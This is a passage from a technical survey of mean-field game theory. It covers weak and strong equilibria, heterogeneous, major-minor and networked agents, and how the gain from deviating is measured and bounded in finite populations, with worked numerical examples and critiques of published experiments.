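Lacker's proof makes this precise by comparing the probability of each outcome with and without a deviation. Let $A$ be any event that concerns the whole crowd, such as "the population ends up on the left". Let $\mathbb P(A)$ be its probability when nobody deviates, and $\mathbb P_k(A)$ its probability when agent $k$ does. If the deviation changes the agent's drift by at most $\delta$, in units where the noise has variance 1 per unit of time, working out the constants over a horizon $T$ gives

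$$\Big|\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\mathbb P_k(A)-\mathbb P(A)\Big|\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac{e^{\delta^2T}-1}{N}}.$$

For $\delta=T=1$, the bound is 6.6 percentage points with 100 agents and 0.7 with 10,000. A few agents may still have a large influence, for instance if everybody watches agent 1, but most cannot. This is enough for the proof because it averages the equilibrium condition over all agents.

### Equilibria with a random flow

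Lacker calls the usual mean-field equilibrium, which has a deterministic flow, *strong*. In a *weak mean-field equilibrium*, the flow can be random even though there are infinitely many agents. Each agent's policy may depend on its own state and on the flow so far, but not on the flow's future. The policy must be optimal given this uncertainty, and the population distribution at each time must match the conditional distribution of one agent's state given the flow up to then.

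Randomness can survive even when individual luck averages out, if the crowd is extremely sensitive near some point. As in the herding game, suppose agents have no control over which side they are on. Let $x$ be the share on the left minus one half, and suppose an imbalance grows at the rate $2\sqrt{|x|}$. Starting from $x_0>0$, it reaches $(\sqrt{x_0}+t)^2$ at time $t$. With 10,000 agents and a typical chance imbalance of 0.005 toward the left, about 83% of them are on the left at time 1/2. With a trillion agents, the starting imbalance is 10,000 times smaller, but 75% are still on the left at that time. If the initial imbalance had been toward the right, the same shares would have been on the right.

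So in the limit the population tips left or right with equal probability, and the flow is random. In the original herding game, whose transition rule is Lipschitz, the population takes longer to tip as agents are added, so the limit over a fixed horizon is a deterministic even split.

In this example the random flow is a lottery between two deterministic ones, each of which is a strong equilibrium. Not every weak equilibrium has this form. Suppose agents must pack before the crowd tips, and can pack for the left, for the right, or less conveniently for both. If they know the crowd will go left, they pack for the left. If the two sides are equally likely, they may all pack for both. When the crowd then goes left, the resulting flow isn't a strong equilibrium, because an agent who knew it in advance would have packed for the left. According to Lacker, every weak equilibrium of a one-shot game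 is a lottery over strong ones.

If drift doesn't depend on the crowd, crowding makes places less attractive (a monotonicity condition much like the one for fictitious play), and rewards satisfy certain linearity and concavity conditions, there is only one weak equilibrium and it is strong. Every sequence of approximate closed-loop equilibria then converges to it. Lacker's method gives no rate for this convergence.

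*Large population games with interactions through controls and common noise* (2021) extends the analysis of closed-loop limits to agents who respond to each other's actions as well as their states. The limits are again generalised mean-field equilibria, which the paper calls measure-valued.

### Which equilibria finite games select

A mean-field game can also have several equilibria of which finite games approach only some. In the tipping example above, an even split that lasts forever satisfies the mean-field equations because the growth rate is zero at $x=0$, but no large finite population stays evenly split.

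The same kind of selection occurs without any dynamics in the two-option game, where option A carries no penalty only when exactly half the agents choose it. The mean-field equilibria are $p=0$ and $p=\tfrac12$. In a Nash equilibrium with more than two agents, an agent that sometimes chooses A must be certain of an exact split whenever it does, because otherwise B would be better. With 101 agents an exact split is impossible, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose B. With 100 agents there are also equilibria in which a fixed group of 50 always chooses A and the rest always choose B. The average policy in these equilibria is $p=\tfrac12$, although no agent randomizes.

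This selection occurs only if equilibria must be exact. With 101 agents and $f(x)=|x|$, if 50 choose A and 51 choose B, no agent can gain more than 0.005 by switching, and that maximum falls like $1/N$ as agents are added. If every agent instead chooses by flipping a fair coin, the possible gain is about 0.020. An analyst who considers gains this small negligible has no reason to discard $p=\tfrac12$.

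Lacker proves that if the drift is also Lipschitz in the population distribution, every strong mean-field equilibrium is the limit of approximate closed-loop finite-game equilibria whose errors go to zero. This can fail for exact equilibria. Lacker cites a study of a game in which agents choose when to stop, where only some mean-field equilibria are limits of exact finite-game equilibria.

Every weak equilibrium is a limit of open-loop approximate equilibria, but Lacker had only partial results for closed-loop ones. All the closed-loop examples in the 2018 paper are lotteries between strong equilibria, and the paper left open whether an equilibrium like the packing example could be a closed-loop limit. Agents in a finite population can watch the crowd closely, which may be an obstacle. If the crowd already leans slightly to the left while they are packing, they can guess where it will go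 and pack for that side.

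## What changes when agents are not identical?

Traders have different costs and drivers have different destinations, but nearly all the results so far assume that every agent has the same rewards and transition probabilities. Some differences can easily be made part of the state. If each driver's starting state includes a destination that never changes, all drivers follow the same rules and the theory still applies. But the number of states grows with the number of types, and the bounds grow with it, so this approach helps little when almost every agent has its own type.

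Differences that the state does not record affect the transfer argument at particular steps. They don't stop luck from averaging out, because the average of $N$ independent draws stays close to its mean even if each draw comes from a different distribution. But the mean is no longer $\Gamma(\hat\mu_h,\pi_h)$. If some agents move more readily than others, tomorrow's distribution depends on which agents are in each state as well as how many. Suppose every agent's transition probabilities are within $\alpha$ of a common set. The recursion for the crowd's error becomes

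$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+\alpha+\frac{c}{\sqrt N}+\frac2N.$$

The update map can amplify $\alpha$ like any other error, and adding agents does not reduce it.

Symmetry also made it enough to check one agent's gain from deviating instead of every agent's. If an agent's rewards are within $\beta$ of the common rewards at every step, its total reward from any policy differs from the total under the common rewards by at most $\beta H$, so its gain from deviating differs by at most $2\beta H$. An error term for asymmetry therefore has to measure the gaps in both transitions and rewards.

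### Approximately symmetric games

Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, construct a mean-field game from any $N$-agent game, symmetric or not. An agent's reward may depend on which of the others is in which state and taking which action, so they hold the agent's own state and action fixed and average its reward over all permutations of the others. The average depends only on how many of the others are in each state and taking each action. It is defined only for distributions that $N-1$ agents can form, but the Kirszbraun–Valentine theorem extends it to all distributions without increasing its Lipschitz constant. Averaging over the agents then gives a common reward function, and the same procedure gives common transition probabilities.

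The game is *α,β-symmetric* if each agent's transition probabilities differ from the common ones by at most $\alpha$ (in the sum of absolute differences) and its reward differs from the common reward by at most $\beta$. Both conditions must hold for every state, action and arrangement of the other agents. With rewards between 0 and 1, every game satisfies this with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, so the definition is informative only when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small.

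Suppose all $N$ agents follow an equilibrium policy of the induced mean-field game. Yardim and He prove that no agent can gain more than order

$$\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\alpha\Big)H^2\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})+\beta H$$

by deviating. As $N$ grows, the bound falls to $\alpha H^2(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})+\beta H$ and no further. With $H=10$, $L=1$ and hidden constants of 1, this is $1000\,\alpha+10\,\beta$, while the maximum reward is 10. A reward gap of 0.001 then contributes 0.01, but a transition gap of 0.001 contributes 1. At $L=1.5$ the same transition gap contributes about 11, which makes the bound useless.

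For the bound to be useful, $L$ must also stay bounded as agents are added. Yardim and He ensure this by requiring that a change in one agent's state or action change any other agent's reward and transition probabilities by at most order $1/N$, which rules out dominant players.

Averaging over all rearrangements of a thousand agents is impossible in practice, but a learning algorithm can avoid it. Yardim and He let all agents play the same policy in the actual game and estimate the value of each action from the rewards of one of them. After $M$ simulated games, the mean squared error relative to the induced game is of order $1/M+1/N+\alpha^2+\beta^2$. Another algorithm uses these estimates to shift the policy gradually toward better actions, with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. It requires the induced game to be monotone, as it is in congestion games where agents have different tastes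 and different aversions to crowds. The exploitability of the learned policy is then of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon+\alpha+\beta+1/\sqrt N}{\tau}+\tau,$$

where reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ simulated games.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for an exact equilibrium, because the bonus has to be large enough to keep the first term small but small enough not to distort the game. The best compromise gives a bound of about $2\sqrt{\varepsilon+\alpha+\beta+1/\sqrt N}$. Even with unlimited agents and simulations, a reward gap of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.2 when the hidden constants are 1.

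### Sorting agents into groups

A single policy cannot suit every driver if half work downtown and half work at the airport. In *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, Cont and Hu (2025) therefore sort the agents into $K$ groups of sizes $N_1,\dots,N_K$, give each group one reward function and one set of transition probabilities, and replace each group with an infinite population. This gives a mean-field game with $K$ populations, each with its own policy. Each actual agent then follows its group's policy.

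For any such list of policies, whether or not it is an equilibrium, Cont and Hu prove that

$$\text{average exploitability among }N\text{ agents}\;\le\;\text{average exploitability in the mean-field game}+\epsilon_{\text{MF}}+\epsilon_{\text{heter}}.$$

The average could hide a large gain for a few agents, which the bound of Yardim and He would not.

The term $\epsilon_{\text{MF}}$ comes from replacing finite groups with infinite ones. If there are finitely many states and actions, and agents respond only to the distribution of the whole population, it is at most a constant times

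$$\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{N_k}{N}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt{N_k}},$$

which is $\sqrt{K/N}$ for groups of equal size.

The term $\epsilon_{\text{heter}}$ comes from differences within groups. It is a constant times the sum, over all steps, of a reward gap and a transition gap. The reward gap is the root mean square, across agents, of the largest difference between an agent's own reward and its group's reward. The transition gap is that of the agent whose transitions differ most from its group's. If one agent in 10,000 has a reward that is off by 1, it contributes only 0.01 to the reward gap, but one agent with very unusual transitions determines the whole transition gap. Using the worst agent's transition gap is probably stricter than necessary for a bound on average exploitability, since one unusual agent can directly shift the population by only about $1/N$.

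Splitting a group usually makes its members more alike, which lowers $\epsilon_{\text{heter}}$, but it raises $\epsilon_{\text{MF}}$. In one of Cont and Hu's examples, firms produce a good from a raw material for which a share $a$ of them pays $c_1$ and the rest pay $c_2$. Treating the two types separately multiplies $\epsilon_{\text{MF}}$ by $\sqrt a+\sqrt{1-a}$, which is at most 1.41, and eliminates $\epsilon_{\text{heter}}$. Two groups are therefore guaranteed to give the lower bound once the number of firms exceeds a threshold proportional to

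$$\frac1{a(1-a)(c_1-c_2)^2}.$$

Halving the difference in price quadruples this threshold.

### Two groupings of the same producers

We can compare the bound with the actual gains in the production game from earlier, which is simple enough to calculate both. The price is 1 minus the average output, and producing $u$ costs $u^2/2$. Each producer now also has a cost of $\theta$ per unit, where $\theta$ is 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4, with a quarter of the producers at each value.

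A modeler can treat all producers as one group with the average cost of 0.2, or split them into a low-cost group with an average of 0.05 and a high-cost group with an average of 0.35. The average output in the mean-field game is 0.4 either way. With one group, every producer makes 0.4, while with two, the low-cost producers make 0.55 and the high-cost ones make 0.25.

A producer whose true cost differs from its group's average by $\delta$ does best to change its output by about $\delta$, which gains it about $\delta^2/2$. The table compares the average exact gain with the bound, taking all constants as 1.

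| Producers | Grouping | Bound | Actual average exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One group | 0.51 | 0.0110 |
| 8 | Two groups | 0.55 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | One group | 0.26 | 0.0123 |
| 100 | Two groups | 0.19 | 0.0012 |

With eight producers, the bound is lower for one group than for two, although using two groups reduces the actual exploitability by a factor of five. This is partly because $\epsilon_{\text{heter}}$ is proportional to the typical difference in cost, while the actual gain is proportional to the square of that difference.

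$\epsilon_{\text{MF}}$ also adds up a separate error for each group, even though producers respond only to total output, where errors in different groups partly cancel. Cont and Hu's estimate for averages of independent, non-identical agents would give an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ if applied to the whole population at once, however many groups there are. When only the whole population matters, extra groups mainly add computation, because each needs its own policy and flow. Small groups are a problem when agents respond to one group in particular, as passengers do to the prices of five airlines, because the average of five prices remains random however many passengers there are.

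### Finding the best grouping

Cont and Hu also show how to find the grouping with the lowest bound. They assume that agents differ only in their rewards, through a known list of traits $\theta^i$ such as costs, and that rewards are Lipschitz in these traits. They give each group the average of its members' traits.

The problem can then be written as a *mixed-integer second-order cone program*, an optimisation problem that combines yes-or-no decisions with limits on distances. One set of yes-or-no variables assigns each agent to a group, and another records the size of each group. The penalty for every possible size can be calculated in advance, so a complicated function of size becomes a simple sum. The remaining variables are the groups' centres and the agents' distances from them, and a constraint ensures that an agent's distance counts only for its own group. Some groups may stay empty,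 so solving the program also determines the number of groups. With 100 agents and at most 10 groups, there are 2,010 yes-or-no variables.

For a fixed number of groups and a large population, the size penalty becomes negligible and the problem reduces to *K-means clustering*, the standard problem of dividing points into $K$ clusters to minimise the total squared distance to the cluster centres. In the production example, K-means with $K=2$ gives the cheap and expensive groups above and also minimises the actual average exploitability in the limit of many producers. Cont and Hu stress that, in general, their program minimises the bound and not exploitability itself.

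If agents differ in a single trait spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\epsilon_{\text{heter}}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ when they are split into $K$ groups. When states and actions lie in a continuous space of $d\ge3$ dimensions, balancing this against $\epsilon_{\text{MF}}$ suggests using about $N^{1/(d+1)}$ groups, with a bound of order $N^{-1/(d+1)}$. For $d=3$ and 10,000 agents, that is 10 groups and a bound of about 0.1, again with constants of 1. Adding the trait to the state instead would avoid $\epsilon_{\text{heter}}$ but raise the dimension in which the empirical distribution has to converge.

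### Major players

Some agents, such as a dominant firm or an authority that sets tolls, keep their influence however large the population becomes. Putting such an agent in a group of its own does not help, because the mean-field game would replace it with infinitely many copies whose random choices average out, while the actual agent's choices affect everybody. In Cont and Hu's bound, a group of one with a fixed influence on the others contributes an error that does not shrink as the population grows.

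In the earlier two-road example, the first road always costs 1 and the second costs the share of drivers using it. Suppose an authority flips a coin each morning to decide whether to charge a toll of 0.5 on the second road, and drivers see the result before choosing. Without the toll, everyone takes the second road. With the toll, half of them do. The share on the second road is therefore 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, whether there are a thousand drivers or a million, so no deterministic flow describes this population.

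Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games*, study games with one *major player* and $N$ identical *minor players*. A minor player's policy $\pi$ can depend on its own state, the major player's state and the current population distribution. The major player's policy $\pi^0$ can depend on its own state and the distribution. A pair $(\pi,\pi^0)$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no minor player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone, and the major player can't either. There are accordingly two mean-field exploitabilities:

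$$E(\pi,\pi^0)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\pi,\pi^0)-J(\pi,\pi,\pi^0),$$

$$E^0(\pi,\pi^0)=\max_{\pi'}J^0(\pi,\pi')-J^0(\pi,\pi^0).$$

Here $J(\pi',\pi,\pi^0)$ is the expected reward of a minor player who uses $\pi'$ while the other minor players use $\pi$, and $J^0$ is the expected reward of the major player.

When a minor player deviates, the population is random but unaffected, whereas it responds when the major player deviates, because the minor players' policies react to the major player's state. If the authority wants revenue, it collects an average of 0.125 per driver by flipping the coin and 0.25 by always charging the toll, so its exploitability is 0.125. If it assumed that traffic would stay at its untolled level, it would expect to collect 0.5.

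This differs from a *Stackelberg* equilibrium, in which the major player commits to a policy first and the minor players then reach an equilibrium among themselves. Here the minor players' policy stays fixed when the major player considers deviating, although the actions it prescribes may change.

Cui and colleagues prove that an exact equilibrium of the mean-field game is an approximate Nash equilibrium with $N$ minor players, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. They assume finitely many states and actions, a finite horizon, Lipschitz rewards and transitions, and policies that are all Lipschitz in the distribution with a common constant. Their estimate of the difference in rewards holds for every such policy, so the subtraction behind the transfer inequality also applies to policies that are not equilibria. The proof compares expected rewards instead of population paths because the major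 player's random choices keep the paths from converging to a single flow. Cui and colleagues describe the existence of an equilibrium as a difficult question when policies depend on the distribution.

*Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (Carmona and Wang, 2018) proves a bound of order $1/\sqrt N$ in continuous time for both major and minor players. The theorem allows only Lipschitz deviations and requires the number of players to be large enough.

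### Agents who interact with their neighbours

In a network, each agent responds to the agents it is linked to, and two agents can face entirely different surroundings. If everyone has many links, a mean-field theory is still possible. It uses a *graphon*, a symmetric function $G(u,v)$ that gives the strength of the link between agents with labels $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1. Graphons are limits of large *dense* networks, in which the number of links per agent grows in proportion to $N$. In place of the population distribution, an agent with label $u$ responds to a weighted average

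$$Z_u=\int_0^1G(u,v)\,g(v)\,dv,$$

where $g(v)$ summarises the states and actions of agents with label $v$. In equilibrium, the policy of almost every label is optimal given its own $Z_u$, and these policies together produce the averages $Z_u$.

*Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (Amini, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large $N$ such an equilibrium gives an *(ε, p)-Nash equilibrium*, in which at least a share $1-p$ of the agents can gain no more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. It makes sense to exempt a few agents, because the usual measure of distance between a network and a graphon controls the error in $Z_u$ averaged over agents, not the error for each agent. If the average error is 0.001, as many as 1% of the agents could have an error of 0.1.

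Other results cover every agent under stronger assumptions. In *Graphon Mean Field Games and the GMFG Equations* (2020), each node of the network contains a cluster of agents. A deviator's possible gain goes to zero as the networks grow, even if the deviator observes everyone's state, provided that its policy is Lipschitz. *Stochastic Graphon Games* (2021) gives a rate for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. If the agents' labels are a random sample, the gain is at most of order $\sqrt{\log\log N/N}$, which exceeds $1/\sqrt N$ by a factor of only 1.6 at a million agents. However, the bound holds only above a population size that depends on the sample. The equilibria of the finite games also converge to the graphon equilibrium at this rate.

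*Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021) computes equilibria either by sorting agents into classes or by reformulating the game as an ordinary mean-field game. Both methods work because each agent's label acts as its type.

In a sparse network, where each agent has only a few links, averaging fails for a simple reason. An average over $D$ neighbours has random errors of order $1/\sqrt D$, and adding agents elsewhere in the network does not change $D$. Take the two-option game with $f(x)=|x|$, but let the cost of option A depend only on how unevenly an agent's neighbours split. If everyone flips a fair coin, exploitability is zero in the mean-field game. In the finite game, an agent gains the following by always choosing B:

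| Links per agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the population | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Four | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Sorting the agents into groups can't help, because they differ only in their position. Yardim and He's definition does capture the problem. Suppose only two of 10,000 agents choose A. For an agent linked to both of them and to two others, half the neighbours choose A, so the penalty for choosing A is zero, while the average penalty over all rearrangements is almost ½. So $\beta$ is about ½, the entire range of the reward.

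In games with several steps, an agent that deviates also makes up a quarter of what each of its four neighbours observes. The neighbours may react strongly, and their reactions affect the deviator in turn. Agents close to each other never become nearly independent. The graphon limit captures none of these effects because, with a fixed number of links per agent, the share of possible links that exist goes to zero as the number of agents grows. The limiting graphon is therefore zero everywhere and describes agents who do not interact.

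Between these extremes, the number of neighbours matters more than population size. If each of 10,000 agents has 100 neighbours, chance errors are about as large as in a fully connected game with 100 agents. Amini and colleagues mention an extension of the discrete-time theory to sparse networks, but an average over four neighbours is equally random whichever limit is used.

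## How large is the gain from deviating in finite populations that have been tested?

Besides bounding $E_N(\pi)$, one can estimate it by simulating the game with $N$ agents, letting $N-1$ of them follow $\pi$, and searching for the best policy for the remaining one. The estimated gain from deviating is the average return (the total reward in one play of the game) of the policy found, minus the average return from following $\pi$.

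### What can go wrong in a measurement

As with mean-field exploitability, if the search misses the best response, the estimated gain from deviating is too low, and averaging over more episodes does not correct this.

In the two-room game, a fair coin flip decides where each of 100 agents starts, and the policy is to stay. An agent's reward is the share of the population in the other room. An agent that remembers its first reward can gain 0.040 by deviating, but a learner that sees only the time and its own room will find no gain, however long it trains. A learner that has learned to cross after a first reward below 0.45, but not yet after one of 0.47, will find a gain of 0.024, or 60% of the true gain.

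Sampling noise is the other problem. Suppose luck that has nothing to do with an agent's choices also affects its return, with a standard deviation $\sigma=1$. Averaging over $n$ episodes with the deviation and $n$ without it gives a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a gain $g$ to equal two standard errors, we need

$$n=8\,(\sigma/g)^2.$$

Detecting the gain of 0.040 takes about 5,000 episodes of each kind. With 10,000 agents the gain is 0.0040, so detecting it takes 500,000 episodes of each kind, and each episode has 100 times as many agents to simulate. The total computation is 10,000 times larger. In general, if the gain falls like $1/\sqrt N$ and $\sigma$ stays the same, the computation needed to detect it grows like $N^2$.

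A standard trick can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. If each episode with the deviation uses the same random draws as an episode without it, the luck cancels when we subtract the returns. In this example, about nine pairs of episodes are then enough for 100 agents. The trick works less well when the deviation changes later events, because the two episodes then become less similar. It also doesn't help find a best response that the search has missed.

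### Routing games

Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, noted that earlier work on mean-field routing had not checked how well the mean-field policy performs with finitely many vehicles, although this was the main reason for computing it. In their game, a vehicle's travel time on a road depends on the share of vehicles already there when it enters. The vehicle chooses its next road when that time runs out, and its cost is the total duration of the trip. Congestion therefore affects the transitions as well as the costs.

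One study tested two small networks that are standard examples in traffic theory, the Pigou network (two parallel roads) and the Braess network, and found the mean-field approximation generally very accurate beyond a few dozen vehicles. It also solved the mean-field game for Sioux Falls, a network with 76 links, with more than 14,000 vehicles over 100 time steps.

A static calculation suggests why a few dozen drivers can be enough on two roads. In the earlier two-road example with the toll of 0.5, it is a mean-field equilibrium for everyone to flip a fair coin. Among N drivers, one who takes the second road adds to its congestion and has an expected cost of $1+1/(2N)$, so always taking the first road gains $1/(4N)$. With 30 drivers this is 0.008, less than 1% of the cost of the trip. The transfer inequality allows a gain of up to $1/N$, or 0.033, which is only four times the actual gain.

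Travel times in these tests depend on the *share* of vehicles on a road, so increasing N divides the same traffic into smaller units, whereas adding cars to an actual road would also increase congestion. We can't infer from the result for two small networks how many vehicles a larger one needs, because drivers in a larger network make more choices in a row and early errors have more time to spread.

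### Games with 1,000 and 2,000 agents

Yardim and He measured exploitability in the N-agent game itself, using two games whose agents differ slightly. The first is a version of rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 agents and 10 steps. Each agent plays against the population as a whole, pays a penalty for choosing a popular move, and has its own payoffs for winning and losing. The second is an epidemic with 1,000 agents and 20 steps. At each step an agent isolates or goes out, and a healthy agent that goes out may catch the infection from infected agents who are also out. Agents differ in how easily they catch it, how fast they recover and how much they dislike isolation.

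Yardim and He found best responses with a brute-force bandit algorithm, which keeps trying the options that could still turn out best given the results so far. This took about two hours per policy, while training the policy took 5 to 20 minutes.

Yardim and He compared one shared policy with a separate policy for each agent. Separate policies can in principle fit every agent's preferences exactly, but they had trouble converging, while the shared policy quickly reached low exploitability in both games. The results are plotted without numerical values, so they allow only a rough comparison with the theory.

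The most useful test here starts from an exact mean-field equilibrium of the epidemic game. Its mean-field exploitability is zero, so any gain from deviating in the 1,000-agent game comes from the finite population and the differences between agents. Yardim and He separately varied the size of the differences in transitions ($\alpha$) and in rewards ($\beta$). They describe the effect on exploitability as very small at first, rising when the parameter being varied is around 0.1.

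The theoretical bound is useless here because it far exceeds the most an agent can earn, which is 20 when rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Even if the population update map never magnifies errors ($L=1$) and all hidden constants are 1, the finite population alone adds $20^3/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 250, to the bound. A transition gap of 0.1 would add another 800.

In the rock-paper-scissors game, the transitions do not depend on the population, so the better bound of order $H/\sqrt N$ applies. If its constants are 1, this bound is 0.22 for 2,000 agents, compared with a maximum reward of 10. The differences in rewards, with $\beta\approx0.1$, add another 1. The total of about 1.2 rules out most possible gains, but adding agents would barely lower it because only the 0.22 shrinks as $N$ grows.

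Yardim and He also trained policies for 1,000 taxis, a game with more than $2^{30}$ states and 128 steps. They report average rewards for this game but not exploitability. This is also the game where a best response would be hardest to find.

### Up to 10,000 agents

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) covers the widest range of population sizes, with experiments at five sizes from 100 to 10,000 agents. In its method, a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, learns from logged data to produce plausible plans for a whole population. The agents carry out the first action of each plan and then plan again.

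To estimate $E_N$, Li and colleagues let one agent deviate in the simulator. They trained three deviators using 50,000 simulated episodes. Two used policy-gradient methods, and the third greedily followed estimated action values. They then averaged returns over 1,000 evaluation episodes and kept the best of the three. All three reached similar returns, which is reassuring, though they could all have missed the same more profitable policy.

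With 1,000 episodes for each average, the standard error of the gain is about $0.045\sigma$, so gains much below $0.1\sigma$ are hard to distinguish from zero. Keeping the best of three noisy scores also raises the estimate, by about $0.027\sigma$ on average if the deviators are equally good and their errors are independent. Noise can therefore push the estimate above the true exploitability, although Li and colleagues call it a lower bound.

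Li and colleagues report that the estimated gain falls roughly like $1/\sqrt N$ in all three of their games. With 10,000 agents, the normalised gain is below 0.02 in two games and below 0.05 in the third. These levels are hard to interpret. They divide the gain by $r_{\max}H/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of a reward. Discounting limits any total reward to $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so no gain can exceed twice that, and the normalised gain cannot exceed $2/H$. In the third game $H$ is 100, so the ceiling is 0.02 and every policy would score below 0.05. But Li and colleagues also mention a remaining error of up to 0.038, which is above the ceiling, so the published numbers may use some other scale.

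The games themselves raise further doubts:

- In *Gaussian Squeeze*, all agents receive the same reward, which depends on their combined actions. In the mean-field game nobody can affect this reward, so every policy has zero exploitability, including very bad ones. If the reward is smooth, a lone deviator among N agents can change it only by order $1/N$.
- In the *Ising* game, an agent earns more by matching its nearest neighbours on a grid. This is a sparse network, so the improvement with N must have a cause other than averaging. One possibility is that every dataset holds 1,000 episodes, so a larger population also supplies more training data.
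- In *Battle*, two teams fight each other, and the reported figure is what a whole team could gain by switching. That is a coalition's gain, which can be much larger or smaller than one agent's.

Li and colleagues also compare one of their theoretical bounds with measurements in Battle. The bound is on the distance between the finite population and its mean-field limit, not on the gain from deviating, and it is too high by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.55. Because they fitted the bound's constant to the same measurements, the comparison supports the rate at which the distance shrinks but gives little evidence of how loose the bound would have been without that fitting.

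### Why average rewards are not a substitute

Yang's simulations measured rewards and population distributions, but not the gain from deviating. As the population grew from 10 to 2,000, the standard deviation of the average reward across runs fell from 0.016 to 0.001. This shows that large populations behave predictably, but an agent in one might still gain by deviating.

In Yang's resource game, high average rewards can be a sign of exploitability. Each of the five resources gives a reward of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5, minus the square of the share of agents using it. In equilibrium, 62.5% of a large population uses the best resource, the rest use the second best, and everyone earns 1.109. The average reward is highest, at about 1.171, when the population splits roughly 45%, 35% and 20% over the best three. But the best resource then gives 1.294, so an agent earning the average could gain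 0.12 by always choosing it.

With 100 agents, those following Yang's learned policy received an average reward between 1.109 and 1.158, depending on how many agents chose at once. If rewards depend on the final shares, as the reported averages imply, an average of 1.158 requires at least one resource with a reward of at least 1.21. An agent who always chose that resource would gain roughly 0.05. So the runs with the highest rewards were probably further from equilibrium than those with the lowest.

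In Yang's other experiment, agents queue for servers. With 50 agents, each earns 8.29 under the learned policy, compared with 6.38 under a greedy rule based only on immediate rewards. All agents switch policy at once in this comparison, so it does not measure exploitability.

| Experiment | Agents | What the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Cabannes and colleagues, small road networks | From a few to beyond a few dozen | Average gain from deviating |
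| Yardim and He, rock-paper-scissors | 2,000 | $E_N$, as curves |
| Yardim and He, epidemic | 1,000 | $E_N$, as curves |
| Yardim and He, taxis | 1,000 | Rewards only |
| Li and colleagues, Ising and Gaussian Squeeze | 100 to 10,000 | Estimated $E_N$, normalised |
| Li and colleagues, Battle | 100 to 10,000 | Gain of a whole team, normalised |
| Yang, resources | 10 to 2,000 | Rewards and distance between populations |
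| Yang, queues | 50 to 150 | Rewards only |

A proper test of the theory would report $E$, $E_N$ and the numerical value of the bound for the same policy at several population sizes. The epidemic experiment comes closest, but it uses a single population size.

### Does the guarantee mean anything for 25 agents?

Many benchmarks in multi-agent reinforcement learning have between 2 and 25 agents. Garrido-Merchán argues that mean-field methods come with no guarantee at this scale. The rate $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.316 for 10 agents and 0.010 for 10,000, "before the problem-dependent constant is applied". According to this argument, the bound for so few agents permits a gain from deviating of the same order as the range of payoffs, but the bound is informative for applications with 1,000 agents or more.

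How much the bound rules out depends on its constant. Suppose the bound is $C/\sqrt N$ and no agent can gain more than 1. The bound then rules out nothing when $N\le C^2$. If $C=1$, it rules out gains above 0.316 with 10 agents and above 0.2 with 25, which is weak but still informative. For the bound to be uninformative in all benchmarks with up to 25 agents, $C$ must be at least 5.

In games with many steps, $C$ can easily be larger than that. For a ten-step game with $L=1$ and hidden constants of 1, the general Lipschitz bound is $100/\sqrt N$ times the maximum reward. As Garrido-Merchán says, the bound rules out no possible gain for 25 agents. The same is true for 1,000 agents, and the bound becomes informative only above 10,000.

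The gain from deviating can also be small when the bound is empty. The table gives exact gains for some of the one-step games in earlier sections, when all agents play a mean-field equilibrium by producing ½ or flipping a fair coin. Payoffs in each game span at most one unit.

| Game | Gain with 10 agents | Gain with 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Producers choosing their output | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Two options, $f(x)=x^2$ | 0.013 | 0.005 |
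| Two roads, one with a toll of 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Two options, $f(x)=\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| Two options, cost of 1 unless the split is exactly even | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| *For comparison:* $1/\sqrt N$ | 0.32 | 0.20 |

In the first four games, ten agents are enough to make the gain much smaller than $1/\sqrt N$. In the last one it is larger, because the payoff is discontinuous and the Lipschitz bound doesn't apply. Even in a Lipschitz game, a large population doesn't guarantee a small gain. In the 20-step herding game, an agent among a million can gain 3.2 out of a possible 10 by deviating, while $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.001.

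Garrido-Merchán advises describing mean-field methods on small benchmarks as heuristics, which is reasonable for anyone who relies on the general theorem alone. But researchers need the theorem least on small benchmarks, because they can measure the gain from deviating directly. If the gain falls like $1/\sqrt N$ and the noise in returns stays the same, detecting it among 10,000 agents takes about 160,000 times as much simulation as among 25.
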